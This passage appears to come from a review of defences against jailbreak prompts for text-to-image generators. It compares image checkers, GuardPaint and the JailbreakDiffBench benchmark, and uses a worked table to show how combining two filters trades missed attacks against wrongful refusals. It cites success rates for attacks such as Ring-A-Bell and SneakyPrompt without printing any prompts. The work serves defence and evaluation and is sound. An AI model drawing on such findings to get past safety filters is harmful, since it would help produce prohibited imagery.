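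*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* instead varies the starting noise during training, without using any adversarial prompts. This modestly reduced ESD's failures under the Ring-A-Bell attack, from 46% to 36%.

### Checking the picture

An image checker examines the picture, so it doesn't matter whether the prompt was a sentence, a mixed-language word or gibberish. It should also be less sensitive to dialect, since Kim and colleagues found that dialect had little effect on the pictures. The main drawback is that the service has to generate the picture before it can block it.

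This protection depends on the checker's accuracy. El Khader and colleagues cite results for several checkers on a collection that includes violent, hateful and other unsafe pictures as well as sexual ones. Stable Diffusion's built-in checker caught 52% of the unsafe pictures, and 41% of the pictures it flagged were safe. The low catch rate is unsurprising, because all 17 of its stored concepts are sexual. Multi-headed SC, which has a separate output for each of five kinds of unsafe content, caught 78%, and 13% of the pictures it flagged were safe.

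Millière suggested a check that would need no new classifier. The service would retrieve the words closest to the finished picture in the shared space for text and pictures, then compare them with its list of banned words. For a picture of a bird, it would retrieve "bird", whatever the user had typed. But this check would have the same weakness as Stable Diffusion's checker, which blocked harmless pictures that lay near a forbidden concept in CLIP's space.

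Another defence, *GuardPaint*, checks the picture during denoising, before it is finished, and redraws unsafe regions. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this lowered SneakyPrompt's success rate from 7.0% to 1.8%. On FLUX.1, the rate fell only from 8.3% to 7.0%. When an attack on this newer type of generator still succeeded, parts of the picture could be blurred or incoherent. These prompts rarely worked even without GuardPaint, so the test provides little evidence of how well it would withstand a new search for prompts that get past it.

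### One layer or several

Jin, Weng and colleagues (2025) developed *JailbreakDiffBench*, a common test for filters and attacks, because safeguards were hard to compare without a standard. They found critical weaknesses in existing filters, which is a reason to use more than one.

In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, the prompt checks and the image check together missed far fewer prohibited pictures than either would have alone. But all the prompts were adversarial, so the test didn't measure how many legitimate requests the extra layer refuses.

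The effect on false alarms depends on how the service combines the layers. Take two filters like the one in the first example, each catching 95% of adversarial prompts and wrongly flagging 1% of the rest, and assume that their errors are independent:

| Rule | Adversarial prompts stopped, out of 1,000 | Honest prompts refused, out of 9,999,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 950 | 100,000 |
| Refuse if either filter flags the prompt | 998 | 199,000 |
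| Refuse only if both filters flag the prompt | 903 | 1,000 |

Requiring both filters to agree removes 99% of the wrongful refusals and lets through 47 more adversarial prompts. It can also reduce computation, because the service runs the second filter only on the about 101,000 prompts that the first one flags. Nvidia's guard model could fill both roles, with a fast mode that gives only a verdict and a slower one that also gives its reasons.

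Real filters won't be fully independent. If two filters were trained on standard English, a harmless sentence in Chicano English might set off both, and the second check would not help the person who wrote it. A text filter and an image checker are less likely to make the same mistake, because an unusual spelling can trigger the text filter without changing what the picture shows.
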